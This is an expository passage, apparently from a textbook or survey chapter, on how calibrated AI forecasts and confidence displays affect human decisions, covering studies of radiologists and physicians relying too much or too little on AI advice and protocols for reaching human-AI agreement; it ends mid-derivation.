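$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how common blasts are, and is 0.25 when half the cells are blasts. Reliability measures calibration error as the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the frequency of blasts varies with the person's judgment. It is 0 for someone who gives every cell the same probability and 0.25 for someone who separates the two types perfectly. The table compares the first phase with the last.

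| Display during practice | Reliability | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Category only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration, and the difference from each of the other groups was statistically clear. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and the changes in resolution did not clearly differ. The improvement in calibration is large enough to matter. Summing the components of the Brier score gives the cautious-display group about 0.255 before practice and 0.223 after it, while the other two groups finished at about 0.257 and 0.265. Only the cautious-display group finished with a better score than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% for every cell.

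Participants started out far too certain. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a calibration curve on the log-odds scale, $\operatorname{logit}(q) = \alpha \operatorname{logit}(x) + \beta$, where $x$ is the stated probability and $q$ the actual frequency. This $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different from the parameters of the exaggerated display. An $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0 mean perfect calibration, and an $\alpha$ below 1 means people's probabilities are too extreme. With the cautious display, the average $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 before practice to 0.55 after it. Ignoring the small $\beta$, when participants gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast, it was a blast about 65% of the time before practice and 77% after.

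People seem to have learned to be less certain overall, but not which cells to be less certain about. To check this, Hegeman and colleagues corrected each participant's probabilities with the fitted curve, which removes any general shift in certainty. After that, the judgments were only slightly more informative in the last phase than in the first, and the gain was about the same in all three groups. This analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs, but it agrees with the results for accuracy and resolution. If people learned only a general shift, telling them to move their estimates towards 50% might work as well, but no group received only that instruction.

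The recalibrated display probably failed because it did nothing to correct novices' overconfidence. Almost half of their first-phase answers were already at most 10% or at least 90%, much like the display's. The display didn't make them noticeably worse, either. The last phase followed practice in the same session, so the experiment cannot show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to other tasks.

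### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted to improve people's final answers while AI advice was available. Participants often ignored an advisor that was better than they were, and exaggerating its confidence made them use its advice more. In the study by Hegeman and colleagues, which aimed to improve people's judgments after the AI was gone, participants were overconfident, so the example that helped them was an AI that seemed less confident than its accuracy justified.

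Each display could therefore do harm in the other setting. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that an underconfident AI led people to underuse its advice and gain significantly less accuracy than people with a well-calibrated AI. Someone who consults the white-blood-cell network during a real diagnosis could lose accuracy in the same way, because the network is right 94% of the time and novices only about 70%. Conversely, people who get used to exaggerated confidence might become more confident in their own answers, as in the experiment of Li and colleagues, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test people without the advice afterwards.

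The measures also differed. Besides accuracy, Vodrahalli and colleagues scored people's confidence, counting confidence in the correct answer as a gain and confidence in a wrong answer as a loss. By this measure, anyone who is more likely right than wrong does best by claiming complete certainty. Reliability penalizes that behaviour, so a display could improve people's confidence scores while worsening their reliability.

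Designers can also fit the AI's confidence to the person's own, without aiming to make it exaggerated or cautious. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that if the AI's confidence satisfies an alignment condition relative to the person's, a rational person can make optimal decisions by trusting predictions more when the AI is more confident. In data from four tasks, decisions were better with AI systems that came closer to meeting this condition. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also allows faster learning of the optimal decision policy. But to meet the condition, a designer needs to know about users' own confidence, which Li and colleagues' results suggest can change once people start using the system.

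### What a tuned display gives up

A display tuned to one group's mistakes, like the correction for probability weighting, loses the guarantee that holds for every best responder under calibration. The table gives the average payoff per round in the act-or-not decision for people who take the displayed number literally, assuming calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1. The exaggerated display uses $\alpha = \beta = 1$ in the formula of Vodrahalli and colleagues. The cautious one uses $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0$, so it shows 90% as 75%. These values are illustrative and do not come from either experiment.

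| Threshold $t$ | Forecast itself | Exaggerated display | Cautious display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

With a threshold of 0.5, neither display is harmful, because both leave every forecast on the same side of 50%. With a threshold of 0.9, the exaggerated display leads the literal reader to act on any forecast above about 77%, which is worse for them than never acting. The cautious display makes them wait for a forecast of nearly 99%, so they lose most of the forecasts' value. An experiment that measures only accuracy cannot detect these losses, because choosing the more likely of two answers is a decision with a threshold of 0.5.

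The group the designer tuned the display for may also include people with opposite needs. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with a less confident AI. In their sample, this could have helped the 201 people who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, but it could have hindered some of the 44 underconfident people. The designer would have to estimate which kind of user each person is, which takes many answers whose correctness is known.

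The forecast beneath the display can still be calibrated. Vodrahalli and colleagues depend on this, because a designer who doesn't know how often the advice is right cannot calculate how much to exaggerate it. If the original advice is miscalibrated, their method calibrates it before transforming it. Hegeman and colleagues call the calibrated probability and the teaching signal "distinct design objects". They argue that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any transformation should be explicit and serve a stated purpose. An auditor can then check the forecasts as before, provided the log keeps both numbers.

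This reply preserves the guarantee only for people who can see the forecast and act on it. Someone who sees only the transformed number still faces the losses in the table, however well calibrated the hidden forecast is. The conflict is easier to avoid in teaching, since trainees could practise with the cautious display and then use the calibrated forecast for real decisions. Exaggerated confidence can't be kept out of real decisions in this way, because its purpose is to influence them. Showing the true forecast next to the exaggerated one would restore the guarantee for best responders who use it, but people might then go back to ignoring the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test such a display.

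## Relying too much or too little on AI advice

In most of the examples so far, the person knew nothing beyond the forecast, so any departure from the best response to it was a mistake. Professionals who use AI usually have evidence of their own. A doctor has spoken to the patient, and a technician has heard the machine run. The right action depends on both the forecast and that evidence, and people can give the forecast too much weight or too little. Experiments have found that doctors make both errors.

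### A technician who hears a noise

Suppose a technician with a threshold of $t = 0.4$ gets a forecast of 0.6 in 100 rounds and 0.2 in another 100. The advisor is calibrated, so 60 parts fail in the first group and 20 in the second. Before deciding, the technician also listens for a grinding noise that the advisor cannot detect.

| Forecast | Noise | Rounds | Failures | Frequency | Total payoff from acting |
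|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 60 | 50 | 83% | 26 |
| 0.6 | No | 40 | 10 | 25% | −6 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 30 | 10 | 33% | −2 |
| 0.2 | No | 70 | 10 | 14% | −18 |

The best policy is to act only when the forecast is 0.6 and there is a noise, which earns 26. Best-responding to the forecast alone earns 20, and acting on the noise alone earns 24. All three policies have zero swap regret, so you can't tell from a regret guarantee whether the technician relies on the advisor too much or too little.

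The response loss is misleading here because it assumes the person has no private evidence. Under the best policy, the technician holds back in 40 rounds where the forecast is 0.6. According to the forecast, acting in those rounds was worth 8 in total, so the response loss counts holding back as a loss of 8, although it actually saved 6.

Combining the noise and the forecast correctly is also difficult. Across all 200 rounds, the noise occurs in 60 of 80 failures and 30 of 120 other rounds, so on average it triples the odds of a failure. A technician who treats the noise and the forecast as independent evidence triples the odds at a forecast of 0.2, gets a probability of 43%, and acts. But the true frequency is 33%, because at that forecast the noise only doubles the odds. This technician earns 24, the same as without an advisor.

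### Radiologists who see an AI's predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own evidence. The cases came from the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the patient's chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

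Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients under each of the four combinations of information. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient with and without the AI.

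Radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

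The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 at telling positive cases from negative ones, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided judgments raised the score to 0.88. But when radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's without getting closer to the experts' verdict on average. Access to clinical history reduced the radiologists' average gap to the experts' verdict by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

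The average combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. The radiologists therefore can't have both held accurate beliefs about the AI and used Bayesian updating, the correct way to revise probabilities, because extra information can't make the decisions of someone who does both worse on average.

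To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model

$$\log \frac{\text{belief that the finding is present}}{\text{belief that it is absent}} = b\,\ell_{\text{AI}} + d\,\ell_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{own}}$ is the log-odds from the radiologist's own reading, and $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ is the change in log-odds that the AI's prediction should cause. A Bayesian has $b = d = 1$ and calculates $\ell_{\text{AI}}$ given their own reading, because that reading already reflects some of what the AI detected in the X-ray. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence and gave it too little weight, with $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$.

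Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, a radiologist's own reading gives 40%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is well above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more confident, and with the estimated weights their probability rises to about 50%. But if the AI's lower figure is based on the same cloudy patch the radiologist saw, the correct probability could be below 40%, in which case the radiologist should have become less confident.

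Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. Someone who weights their own evidence correctly but gives the AI's prediction too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, so they never do worse than without it. Ignoring the overlap between the prediction and their own evidence can make them worse off. In 22.5% of the unaided readings, treating the prediction as independent would move the radiologist the wrong way, and seeing the prediction increased the average gap to the experts' verdict by 0.042. In another 25.1%, treating it as independent would move them the right way without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the rest, it would move them the right way but possibly too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects nearly cancel.

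Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this model, but the main results held under several other ways of defining the correct diagnosis. The radiologists also differed widely, and 48% improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

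Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction should decide it. They valued a radiologist's time at \$10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than \$100. At very high costs, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Even where the AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgments, the AI alone did better, and radiologists worked no faster with the predictions.

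This conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see the AI's predictions in many more cases, and the experiment doesn't show whether training or long experience would teach them to do this. The calculation also assumes that radiologists behave the same when they receive only selected cases. But a radiologist who receives a case could infer that the AI was unsure about it.

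### Physicians who receive wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in which incorrect advice misled doctors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

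Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, their unadjusted scores differed by about 23 points on the other three. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarizes medical research.

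The trial shows that physicians' diagnoses depended on the advice, but it is less clear that they relied on it too much. Automation bias means following advice when one's own evidence should have led to another decision. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the lower score might be partly due to missing the correct advice that helped the other group. Anyone who gives some weight to a usually accurate advisor will also do worse when it is wrong, even if that weight is right on average.

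Even someone who underweights an AI can therefore appear to have automation bias in such a trial. Take a radiologist with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, and suppose again that 10% of patients have the finding. The radiologist's own reading gives a probability of 20%, but the AI wrongly gives 95%. Under the model, the radiologist's probability rises to 53%, enough to reverse a decision made at a 50% threshold. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to predictions with natural errors, whereas the physician trial tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice.

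Differences between the tasks may also have affected how much people relied on the advice. The radiologists saw a probability next to a type of image they interpret for a living. The physicians could read a complete diagnosis from ChatGPT and had only a written case to check it against, so they may have had little private evidence. They also had about 12 minutes per case, whereas the radiologists had no explicit time limit. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so their effects are unknown.

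### Trusting the wrong amount or in the wrong cases

Many studies call reliance appropriate if people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. When people using an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. But if most of their errors came from accepting incorrect recommendations, they also seem to have relied on it too much.

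Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right. The person first makes a judgment alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and chooses between the two. Their reliance level is how often they choose the AI's recommendation when the two differ. The framework uses four payoffs:

- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgment.
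- $R$, the benchmark, is the payoff from choosing rationally in each case.
- $R^m$ is the best payoff possible at the person's actual reliance level.
- $B$ is what the person actually earns.

The possible gain from combining the two recommendations is $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$. The person's shortfall, measured in units of this gain, has two parts:

$$\frac{R-B}{\Delta} = \underbrace{\frac{R-R^m}{\Delta}}_{\text{reliance loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{R^m-B}{\Delta}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}.$$

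Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In the technician's example, the noise and the forecast imply different actions in 70 rounds. In 30 of them, the advisor forecasts 0.2 despite a noise, and a rational technician follows the advisor. In the other 40, a rational technician goes by the absence of noise instead of the forecast. The benchmark is 26 and the baseline is 24, so $\Delta$ is 2.

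| When the two differ, the technician | Reliance level | $B$ | $R^m$ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes by the noise | 0% | 24 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the advisor in a random 43% of rounds | 43% | 22.3 | 26 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Always follows the advisor | 100% | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The technician in the middle row follows the advisor exactly as often as a rational person would, yet earns less than by ignoring it.

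The radiology experiment does not allow an exact calculation, because the radiologists reported probabilities instead of choosing between two recommendations. But the results indicate both kinds of loss. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists who saw its prediction, so they should have followed it more closely. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than it without its help, but those who saw its prediction still let it change their minds. Trusting the AI more in every case would have helped with the confident predictions and made the errors on the uncertain ones worse.

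A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues that could address both losses. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which could help them decide how much to trust it overall. This group also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models, which could help them tell good advice from bad. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

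The trial tested the two cues only together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light also gave physicians new evidence about the case, in effect a second opinion. Even physicians who already weighted ChatGPT's advice perfectly could have benefited from that evidence, so the improvement doesn't prove that the cues corrected a bias.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

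People can tell good advice from bad more easily if greater confidence always means a higher chance of the event. Calibration does not ensure this for someone with evidence of their own. Suppose the rounds with a forecast of 0.6 in the technician's example stay the same, but in those with a forecast of 0.2, 5 of 70 parts with a noise fail and 15 of 30 without one fail. The forecasts are still calibrated, and parts with a noise still fail more often overall, 42% of the time compared with 36%.

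The best policy now earns 29 by acting when the forecast is 0.6 and there is a noise, or when the forecast is 0.2 and there is none. A sensible technician is unlikely to find it, because it means acting when both signs are reassuring but not when only one is worrying. Policies of acting more when the warnings are stronger earn at most 26. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proves that there are infinitely many such cases, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative, yet every sensible policy of this kind earns less than the best one.

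Alignment excludes these cases by requiring that the event never becomes less likely when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both increase. If violations are at most $\alpha$ in all but a small fraction of cases, some sensible policy comes close to the best possible payoff. For the act-or-not decision, the shortfall is at most $\alpha(1 + t/2)$ per round. With $t = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this bound is 0.06, nearly half of the 0.13 per round that the best policy earned in the original example. The theorem does not guarantee that people will find such a policy.

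One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the person's own confidence. The interface must then ask for the person's judgment before showing the forecast. In the original example, it would show 33% when the technician hears a noise and the forecast would otherwise have been 20%. With perfect calibration at every confidence level, the technician can best-respond to the displayed number because it already reflects the noise. But if they treat it as independent of the noise, as the radiologists treated the AI's predictions, they triple the odds again, arrive at 60%, and wrongly act.

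*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment with 703 participants in a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black. The participant then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise the guess. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

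The AI was calibrated by design. For every confidence value it showed, there were two piles, one with more red cards than that value implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. The largest violation of alignment was 0.06 in the group that saw a fair sample, 0.10 in the group that saw cards biased away from the AI's confidence, and 0.20 in the group that saw cards biased towards it.

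When participants' first guess was the worse one, given the true share of red cards, they were more likely to switch in the two groups with higher alignment than in the low-alignment group, by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. But changing the cards also changed how often the AI could correct a mistake. In the low-alignment group, the cards and the AI tended to mislead participants in the same direction, while in the group with the bias away from the AI, the AI usually favoured the right colour when the cards were misleading. The large difference may partly reflect how often the AI could correct mistakes, rather than a better sense of when to trust it.

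A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its participants saw cards with the same bias as the low-alignment group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI using the confidence of 302 other participants. This reduced the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved by only about 2 percentage points, whether participants had started with the better or the worse guess, and the evidence was weak for those who had started with the worse one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from better recalibration, but the experiment did not test this.

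People might also need time to learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* measures regret against the best policy that uses both the AI's confidence and the person's. Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right action separately for every combination of the two confidence levels. With $H$ levels of human confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, any learning method can have regret of order $\sqrt{HBT}$ over $T$ rounds. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of their own, and an algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{HT\log T}$. For four human levels, 100 AI levels and 1,000 rounds, these expressions equal about 632 and 166, ignoring constant factors.

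The algorithm also worked on data from the card game and from the four tasks of Vodrahalli and colleagues, even though alignment was imperfect. In all cases except the income task, it learned faster than a method that treated every combination separately. But these tests didn't measure how quickly people learn. The theory also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whatever they decide, but a technician who replaces a part early never finds out whether it would have failed.

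### People who follow advice only sometimes

An AI can be calibrated overall and still give poor advice in the cases where a particular person follows it. Suppose an advisor forecasts a 0.6 chance of failure for each of 100 old parts and 100 new ones. If 90 of the old parts and 30 of the new ones fail, the advisor is calibrated. A technician with $t = 0.4$ who follows the advice for every part earns 40. Another technician with the same $t$ always replaces old parts and uses the advice only for new ones. This technician replaces all the new parts and loses 10 on them, so the advice does harm in the only cases where they use it.

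*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) considers predictors that are robust to this kind of selective compliance. In the example, an advisor with data on the parts' age could make its forecasts unbiased for old and new parts separately. It would then forecast 0.9 for the old parts and 0.3 for the new ones, and both technicians would best-respond.

As with people who shift their threshold, the forecasts need to be unbiased within the groups of rounds that the person's behaviour creates. Here, the groups are the rounds where the person follows advice to act and the rounds where they follow advice to hold back. An advisor can meet this requirement for many patterns of compliance at once without knowing which one fits a given person.

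This works only if compliance depends on information the advisor has. In the original noise example, a technician might replace every noisy part and follow the advisor only on the quiet ones. For this technician, a forecast of 0.6 corresponds to a failure rate of 25%. For one who consults the advisor only about noisy parts, the same forecast corresponds to 83%. If the advisor cannot detect the noise and the technicians do not tell it what they heard, no single number is right for both.

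## Reaching agreement with a person over several rounds

An advisor that cannot detect the grinding noise can still learn about it if the technician answers the forecast with their own probability. The advisor can then revise its forecast, and the exchange can continue until the two numbers are close. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* that such conversations end within a limited number of messages and make the forecasts more accurate. Neither party has to be perfectly rational, but the person's messages have to be calibrated, and few people give calibrated probabilities.

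### Who speaks when

Each case, such as one machine part, has its own conversation, and a round is one message in it. The AI sends a forecast in round 1, the person replies with a forecast in round 2, and they keep alternating. The conversation ends when a forecast differs from the previous one by less than a chosen precision $\varepsilon$. Both parties then see the outcome and move on to the next case. They can base their forecasts on anything they have observed, but they share only the forecasts.

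The technician who treats the noise and the forecast as independent triples the odds of failure after a noise and divides them by three when there is none. After a forecast of 0.2 and a noise, this technician replies 0.43. An advisor with a record of earlier conversations can look up how often parts failed after a reply of 0.43, and it answers with that frequency, 0.33. The technician's reply was too high, but the advisor could still learn about the noise from it.

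With a precision of 0.1, the conversation ends here, because 0.43 and 0.33 differ by slightly less than 0.1. But the technician's threshold is 0.4, so the two numbers lead to different actions. The protocol returns the last message, 0.33, and a technician who adopts it does not act, which is the correct decision. A technician who sticks to 0.43 acts and loses 0.07 per part on average.

The condition that Collina and colleagues place on both parties is conversation calibration. Suppose the speaker receives the message $p$ and answers with $m$. In all cases that reach this round with the same pair of messages, the event must occur a fraction $m$ of the time:

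$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid m, p) = m.$$

The definition groups the other party's messages into narrow intervals, because exact numbers may never repeat. The condition does not depend on anything said before the last message. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it no matter how the other party behaves, and also meets the much stronger condition of being unbiased given the whole conversation.

An algorithm can make any existing model approximately satisfy conversation calibration. It uses the model's own forecast in round 1. For later rounds, it keeps a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of round number and interval containing the person's last message. In this basic construction, the AI's later messages depend only on the person's last message and past outcomes, so information in the first forecast can reach later rounds only through the person's replies. The guarantee for the AI's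 messages holds however the person behaves, but the algorithm does not calibrate the person.

### Why every disagreement is progress

If the event occurs a fraction $m$ of the time in a group of cases, a forecast of $p$ has an average squared error of $m(1-m) + (p-m)^2$. A calibrated reply of $m$ removes the last term, so if the two messages differ by $D$, the reply cuts the average squared error in that group by exactly $D^2$.

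A conversation continues only if $D$ is at least $\varepsilon$. If more than a share $\delta$ of all cases are still unresolved after a given round, that round has cut the average squared error over all cases by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the number of rounds until at most a share $\delta$ remains unresolved is at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}.$$

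With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound is 1,000 rounds, 500 of which are the person's. For a finite log, Collina and colleagues state a bound twice as large. Even if both parties use the algorithm, reaching that bound takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$ cases, or a billion here, ignoring constants. At 100 parts per working day, this would take about 40,000 years.

These are worst-case figures and a poor guide to how many rounds a person would need. For a binary event, a calibrated first forecast has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which reduces the bound from 1,000 rounds to about 250. In the technician's example, the error starts at 0.20, and no forecast based on the advisor's number and the noise can bring it below 0.155. Because the error can fall by at most about 0.045, at most 10% of cases can remain unresolved after about 45 rounds, and in fact all the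 conversations end in round 3.

A person who stops early keeps the accuracy gained so far, because when the messages are calibrated, each one is at least as accurate on average as the one before. But the theorem allows 10% of cases to stay unresolved, and these could be the most difficult ones or the ones where errors do the most harm. Collina and colleagues didn't test the protocol on people, so we don't know how long real conversations would last.

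### Agreement with limited computation

The protocol is based on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two Bayesians start from the same prior, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that they can get within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except with probability $\delta$, by exchanging a number of messages of order $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$. This number does not depend on how much each of them knows.

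Working out what to say is difficult because, if $n$ yes-or-no facts describe the world, a Bayesian needs a prior over $2^n$ possible states and must update it after every message. Aaronson therefore designed a simulation for agents with limited computing power, who can only sample states they consider possible and evaluate the quantity of interest in each. Sampling gives slightly inaccurate estimates, and a tiny error could change a message when the true estimate lies on the boundary between two messages. The agents add random noise to their messages to hide such errors.

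An outside observer could hardly distinguish these agents from true Bayesians. But the computing time is exponential in $1/(\varepsilon^6\delta^3)$. Ignoring constants, the exponent is one billion when both parameters are 0.1, so the number of steps has hundreds of millions of digits. Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical". *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also studies agents who form approximate beliefs by sampling, but they start without a common prior and must first exchange enough messages to construct one.

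Conversation calibration needs neither the prior nor the sampling. The AI only has to keep its messages unbiased within a manageable number of groups, and the cases can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The tradeoff is that the guarantee covers most cases in a long sequence, whereas Aaronson's covers a single conversation with high probability. Collina and colleagues recover the single-conversation guarantee, with a constant three times as large, if both parties are Bayesians with the same correct prior.

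Even the weaker condition is hard for people to meet. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not just 10% or 15%. Similarly, under conversation calibration, if the event occurs in 90% of the cases where the advisor sends 0.9, the person's replies in those cases must also average 0.9. People who mostly keep their own estimate, as the radiologists did when they saw an AI's predictions, will usually not meet this condition.

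### How much bias the argument tolerates

Suppose the person's reply differs from the event's true frequency by $b$. In the worst case the reply overshoots, so the frequency lies between the two messages and the previous message was off by only $D - b$. The reply then changes the average squared error from $(D-b)^2$ to $b^2$, apart from a term common to both, so the guaranteed cut is

$$(D-b)^2 - b^2 = D^2 - 2bD.$$

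This is positive only if $b$ is less than $D/2$, which means the truth must be closer to the reply than to the message it answers. With a precision of 0.1, the smallest disagreement that keeps a conversation going is 0.1, so the tolerance is 0.05. The table applies this to the technician who always triples the odds or divides them by three.

| Advisor's forecast | Noise | Reply | Failure rate | $D$ | $b$ | Cut if reply were calibrated | Actual cut |
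|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.015 | −0.001 |

At a forecast of 0.2, the technician reacts too strongly to both the noise and its absence. With a noise, the overshoot cancels most of the possible reduction in error. Without one, the bias is slightly more than half the disagreement, so the reply makes the forecast worse. At a forecast of 0.6, the technician reacts too weakly, so the reply cuts the squared error by more than $D^2$. Overall, the replies lower the average squared error from 0.200 to 0.160, and the advisor's answers lower it to 0.155.

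A larger bias can prevent agreement. Suppose the event occurs half the time and the advisor correctly sends 0.5, but the person always replies 0.75. The reply raises the average squared error by 0.0625, the advisor's return to 0.5 removes the same amount, and the conversation never ends. A well-calibrated advisor can compensate for a smaller bias. At a precision of 0.1, each time the advisor disagrees with the person's reply, its message lowers the error by at least 0.01. As long as the person's bias is below 0.1, each exchange of two messages therefore lowers the error in the cases that stay unresolved.

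The novices who judged white blood cells had a mean-square calibration error of about 0.063 before practice. The root-mean-square gap between their stated probability and the true frequency was therefore about 0.25, five times the tolerance of 0.05. Average progress is assured whenever the root-mean-square bias is less than half the root-mean-square disagreement. For people with a gap of 0.25, this condition requires a root-mean-square disagreement of more than 0.5.

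However, the novices judged the images without an advisor, whereas a person in a conversation starts from the advisor's number, which could pull their reply closer to the truth. The novices' calibration error also pools all judgments with the same stated probability, while conversation calibration separates them by the message that came before. An experienced pathologist might be much better calibrated than a novice. If a person exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer applies, but they may still reach agreement, because a bias can also speed up progress, as it did at a forecast of 0.6.

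The published theorem for imperfect calibration tolerates far less miscalibration than 0.05, measured as the smallest average change that would make the messages calibrated. This distance plus the width of the message intervals, summed over both parties, must stay below $\varepsilon^2\delta/3$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1, the person's messages would have to be within about 0.0003 of calibrated ones on average. The condition is this strict because, in the proof, miscalibration in every case counts against progress that might occur in only 10% of cases. No realistic person meets it, so the bound on the number of rounds does not apply to people as it stands.

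### Exchanging actions instead of numbers

Many people would rather say what they would do than state a probability. In another version of the protocol, each party sends only the action that is best according to its own forecast. The conversation ends when each party thinks the other's recommended action has an expected utility within $\varepsilon$ of the best action's. The forecasts need to be unbiased only over cases with the same pair of recommendations. For the act-or-not decision, there are four such pairs.

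The progress argument now uses the payoff instead of the squared error. Suppose the advisor recommends holding back and the person answers "act" because, by their own forecast, acting is worth at least $\varepsilon$ more. If that forecast is unbiased over all cases with these two recommendations, switching to the person's action really does raise the average payoff by at least $\varepsilon$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so disagreements run out after about

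$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

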